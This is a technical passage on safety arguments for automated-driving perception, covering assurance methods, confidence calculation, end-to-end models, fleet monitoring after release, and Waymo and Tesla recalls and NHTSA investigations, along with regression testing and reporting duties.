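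In the train example, the team excludes adversarial attacks because it judged them very unlikely in its risk analysis. The team has to write down this reason and have experts approve it. An assessor can then see the exclusion and challenge it, for instance if someone reuses the argument for a car on city streets.

### From test scores to a failure rate

A common objection to safety arguments is that good scores do not measure how often the system will fail on the road. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* acknowledges that this objection applies to its own method, which does not estimate the probability of harm.

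Even a failure rate measured per encounter depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the example detector fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters by day and 1 of 200 at night. A test with 5% of its encounters at night would give an overall rate of 1 in 833. But if 30% of encounters on the road are at night, the rate on the road is 1 in 455, worse than the permitted 1 in 500.

The team can weight the test results to correct for known differences, but not for conditions that nobody recorded. KI Absicherung responded to this problem by combining direct measurements with evidence about weaknesses and controls, which makes it more plausible that the test results apply elsewhere. But nobody knows how to convert a better robustness score into a lower failure rate. The objection therefore still holds for most of the evidence, and the team should state in the argument which items support a number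 and which support only an assumption.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People who write a safety argument usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. To counter this, Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, includes objections, called defeaters, in the argument. The team has to refute each defeater, fix the problem it identifies, or explicitly accept the remaining doubt.

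The method also limits each step of the argument to one of the five kinds that Chen and colleagues list. The examples here come from the branch for the example detector.

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Rare enough" becomes "at most 1 in 10,000" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about production cars becomes one about identical test cars |
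| Decomposition | Splits a claim into simpler ones | Encounters by day and encounters at night |
| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | 1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000 |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The test report supports "at most 1 in 500" |

A side claim justifies the argument step itself. For example, a team that splits encounters into day and night also has to show that dusk belongs to one of them. Otherwise, the argument could leave out the hour when low sun blinds the camera.

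If a reviewer raises the defeater "the test contains no construction workers", the team can refute it by finding 400 construction workers in the recordings, or collect new encounters. Leaving the doubt unresolved would be hard to defend, because construction workers are common on city streets.

Assurance 2.0 aims for a state in which no credible new information would change the verdict. This is difficult on city streets, where, by the earlier estimate, 1 in 500 encounters involved a kind of road user that the team had never seen. Chen and colleagues also list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems. A biased team might raise only the objections it can easily refute.

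Independent reviewers help find problems, and comparing their findings gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. SMIRK's team used this technique, called capture–recapture, when several people inspected the SMIRK requirements. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

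### Putting a number on confidence

Some methods calculate how strongly an assessor should believe the top claim. The assessor rates each piece of evidence and states how each claim depends on the claims and evidence below it, and software passes the ratings up the tree. Critics object that this takes too much work.

In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort of applying three methods for assessing confidence to an argument with about 350 nodes, a typical size among six published cases. One method uses Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities. Another uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates how acceptable a claim is from how sure the assessor is. The third is their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels from "reject" to "certain".

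| Method | Decisions, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

The hours are based on assumed times, not on measurements of people at work. Diemert and Weber allow five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. For Dempster–Shafer, 22 of the 26 hours come from assuming that every piece of evidence needs two five-minute decisions. In the average case, the effort is also small compared with collecting 10,000 test encounters. A stronger objection to Certus is that, in the worst case, the assessor has to write a separate rule for every combination of levels.

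A more basic objection is that the result depends on the rule for combining ratings. Suppose a claim needs ten independent sub-claims, and the assessor gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. The probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and adding more sub-claims lowers it further. A rule that takes the lowest rating, which is one option in Certus, gives the claim the same rating as its sub-claims, and adding more changes nothing as long as none is weaker.

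The calculated confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release a car, but it can help the team find weak steps in the argument. For example, if halving the rating of the monitor test changes the calculated confidence far more than halving any other rating, the team should check that test first.

### When one model drives the car

The branch for the example detector depends on counting missed pedestrians, which may be impossible in an end-to-end driving system. Even if the model outputs bounding boxes, it may not use them to drive, so a correct box around a pedestrian does not show that the car will brake.

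The claim then has to be about the car's behaviour, for example that it avoids hitting a pedestrian in all but 1 of 10,000 avoidable encounters. Recorded images are no longer enough to test this, because every steering or braking action changes what the camera sees next. The team needs track trials and closed-loop simulation, in which the model's actions change the scene. If the car fails to brake, the team also can't easily tell whether the model overlooked the pedestrian or misjudged what to do. To investigate, the team can insert a pedestrian into an otherwise identical scene and check whether the planned speed falls.

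Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, provide reusable argument templates for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions and a written explanation. One template is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to accelerate while someone is crossing the road. Another is for arguing that it follows safe ones. Both split the claim by driving situation, such as an intersection, a lane change or reversing.

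To fill in the templates, Yu and colleagues extended the usual hazard analysis. For each situation, they listed what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. They applied this to SimLingo, a driving model that uses a single camera in the CARLA simulator. The argument's stated context includes the simulator, the camera and the random movement of pedestrians, so its conclusion does not extend to real streets.

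The templates address a new hazard but leave the problem of the missing detector output largely unsolved. The SimLingo case states the goal for perception as being able to process camera information "properly", which an assessor cannot test without a definition and a limit. Rejecting a dangerous instruction also depends on perception. A model that rejects every test instruction to accelerate towards an adult may still follow one if it fails to recognise a wheelchair user who is crossing.

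Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, organise the safety argument for such systems into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment. Within each phase they examine people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. This structure makes it harder to forget a topic, but evidence of a careful process doesn't show how often the system will fail.

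A manufacturer can also keep a separate pedestrian detector and monitor as a check on the driving model. The branch above would then apply to this check. The argument would need the further claim that a warning from the check always overrides the driving model. Engineers can test or even prove that claim because it concerns ordinary software with defined inputs.

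## Monitoring, recalls and updates after release

The safety argument for the example detector holds only if the test encounters resemble those on the road. The manufacturer can check this once the cars are in service, and has to keep checking because streets, vehicles and clothing change while the trained network stays the same.

### What to watch

Crashes are the clearest warning, but in a safe fleet they are too rare to be the only one. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 km a day. If the safety argument is right, the detector fails about 12 times a month, and the lidar monitor catches 11 or 12 of these failures. Both fail together about once every 50 days. If staff review a month's alarms and confirm 30 real misses, the claim that the detector fails in at most 1 of 500 encounters is almost certainly wrong. The review is tedious because the medium alarm threshold also produces 60,000 false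 alarms a month, which take 167 hours to check at ten seconds each.

Each kind of signal calls for a different response:

| Signal | Illustrative finding | What the team revises |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the input data | Images are darker since the camera supplier changed a part | The data: label new images and repeat the tests |
| Monitor alarms | Many confirmed misses involve people on electric scooters | The network: retrain it with more of these people |
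| Near misses | The car often stops late on wet leaves | The ODD or the required detection range |
| Crashes | The car hits someone whom neither sensor detected | The argument: the monitor's claimed catch rate |

Software can detect a change in the input by comparing the features of each month's images with those of the test images, for example with the Fréchet distance. People still have to label a sample and measure the miss rate, because the distance can grow without the detector getting worse.

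A crash may also reveal a problem outside the detector. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also says that, in its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. By the same figures, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how the cars behave near schools, including their speed.

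If the detector and the monitor both miss a pedestrian and the car happens to pass without contact, none of these signals reveals the miss. To find such cases, the team has to search random recordings by hand or rely on reports from outside the company.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Waymo recalled its cars three times between December 2025 and June 2026. It owns the whole fleet, so a recall meant new software or tighter operating limits, without any garage visits.

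The first 2026 recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The perception system had therefore detected the hazard, though perhaps not the water's depth, but the car still drove on.

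Waymo responded the same day by limiting the conditions in which its cars may drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim limits depend on predicting where water will collect, so they may not help if a water main bursts on a dry day.

The second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to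 recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The new software improves recognition of construction zones, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in one. Twelve of the 13 listed events fell on two days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so a manufacturer should not treat their failures as independent. After the first event, it could also route the rest of the fleet around the site.

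### School buses

The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, this feature could classify it as being in the way and prompt it to move. The car had first responded to the bus correctly, so the fault was mainly in how it acted on what it had recognised.

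Waymo found the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January its count had reached 23, up from the 19 that an NHTSA official cited in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Atlanta's count of nine starts in May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blames, which suggests that the software fault was not the only cause.

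A later violation followed a remote assistant's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because the car was relying on the remote assistant for part of its perception.

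In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

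A better measure would be the share of all school-bus encounters in which a car drives on too early. Waymo says it handles thousands of these encounters a week. If it reviewed 6,000 and found no violations, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 2,000.

### What might have caught the faults

Waymo gives little detail about its tests in the recall reports, so the last column of this table is inference.

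| Recall | Recognition | Action | Methods that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Detected possible deep water | Slowed but drove on | A requirement to stop if the depth is unknown, and a proof that the planner obeys it |
| Construction, Phoenix | Missed the closure signs | Drove in | Searching recordings for closed ramps, and checking the route against planned closures |
| Construction, Bay Area | May have missed the zone | May have put other hazards first | Simulating cones together with a second hazard |
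| School buses | Stopped or slowed for the bus | Drove on too early | Simulating the whole wait, until the bus retracts its arm |

More training images might have helped in Phoenix, where the cars failed to recognise a known object in an important place (a scene-level corner case), but they would probably have done little for the flooded road or the school buses. The cars could have had a perfect average score for detecting buses and still driven past them.

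### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. A runtime monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The document opening that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

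In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each case, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector and the monitor failed together. Tesla concluded that an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also described limitations in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

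In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how often two versions of the monitor were right and wrong, and how many training and test images showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked why Tesla had changed the alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article on a crash of 13 October 2026, describes the inquiry as still under way.

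One of NHTSA's requests concerns changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether these led to more missed detections. Regulators also investigate needless braking on its own. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). It is still investigating 32 reports of false emergency braking in trucks (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026).

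### Updates that break what worked

Engineers call it a regression when a retrained network misses people whom the old version detected. The school-bus fault is a documented case from the road, although it concerned prediction and planning rather than perception. The feature that avoids blocking buses had existed for some time, but it caused the fault only after the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. Waymo does not say whether that change involved retraining.

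A regression suite is a fixed set of scenes that the team runs on every new version. Suppose the old version of the example detector fails in 20 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one fails in 15. If nine of those 15 are encounters the old version handled, and seven of the nine involve cyclists, retraining has probably created a new weakness. The team should add every confirmed failure from the road to the suite and leave these scenes out of training, as with other corner cases kept for testing. Faults like the school-bus one also require closed-loop simulation.

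In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the new version processes live sensor data while the released version drives, and software records where the two disagree. The illustrative fleet has 200 encounters a day, so it would need about eight days without a failure to support the detector's limit of 1 in 500, and 150 days to support the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. Silent operation might have revealed the school-bus fault, because the new version would have planned to move while the released version waited. Silent operation cannot show what would have happened next, because the new version never controls the car.

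A staged release then gives the new version to a few cars first, which limits the harm from a bad update. If 50 of the 1,000 example cars receive it, together they have ten encounters a day. Four weeks without a failure would bound the failure rate at only about 1 in 90 encounters, so this step reveals only frequent faults. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came about a week later.

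The manufacturer also needs a clear definition of a regression. NHTSA asked Tesla for its definition because the company often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, and asked whether the definition had changed over time.

### What crash totals show

Waymo claims "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", a reduction of about 92%, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The ratio alone does not show its precision, which depends on the number of crashes. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and the fleet had five, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 5 to 37. With 600 and 50 crashes, it would be 9 to 16. A fair comparison also needs human drivers on the same kinds of road and equally complete crash reports for both groups.

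A large and precisely measured reduction would be good evidence that the fleet as a whole injures fewer pedestrians on the roads where it drives, but it would provide little evidence about rare situations. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the injury statistics, even though one car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Tesla posted that its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that the system can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA asked the company whether this was accurate. At the rate Tesla gave, an event that happens once in a billion miles would occur about every five days. But Tesla can learn from the event only if software or a person recognises it in the data, and the company had trouble identifying even crashes consistently.

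### Reporting duties

In the US, a standing general order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Such a report prompted an inquiry into the Santa Monica crash within five days, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Reports can also arrive late, as when Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months afterwards. The order does not cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Media reports prompted the inquiry into a Waymo vehicle that did this, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

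A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report even if it has already updated every car, as Waymo had when it decided on the school-bus recall. NHTSA can demand internal documents, and a company that fails to answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service as a condition of approval and to report safety-critical events to the approval authority.
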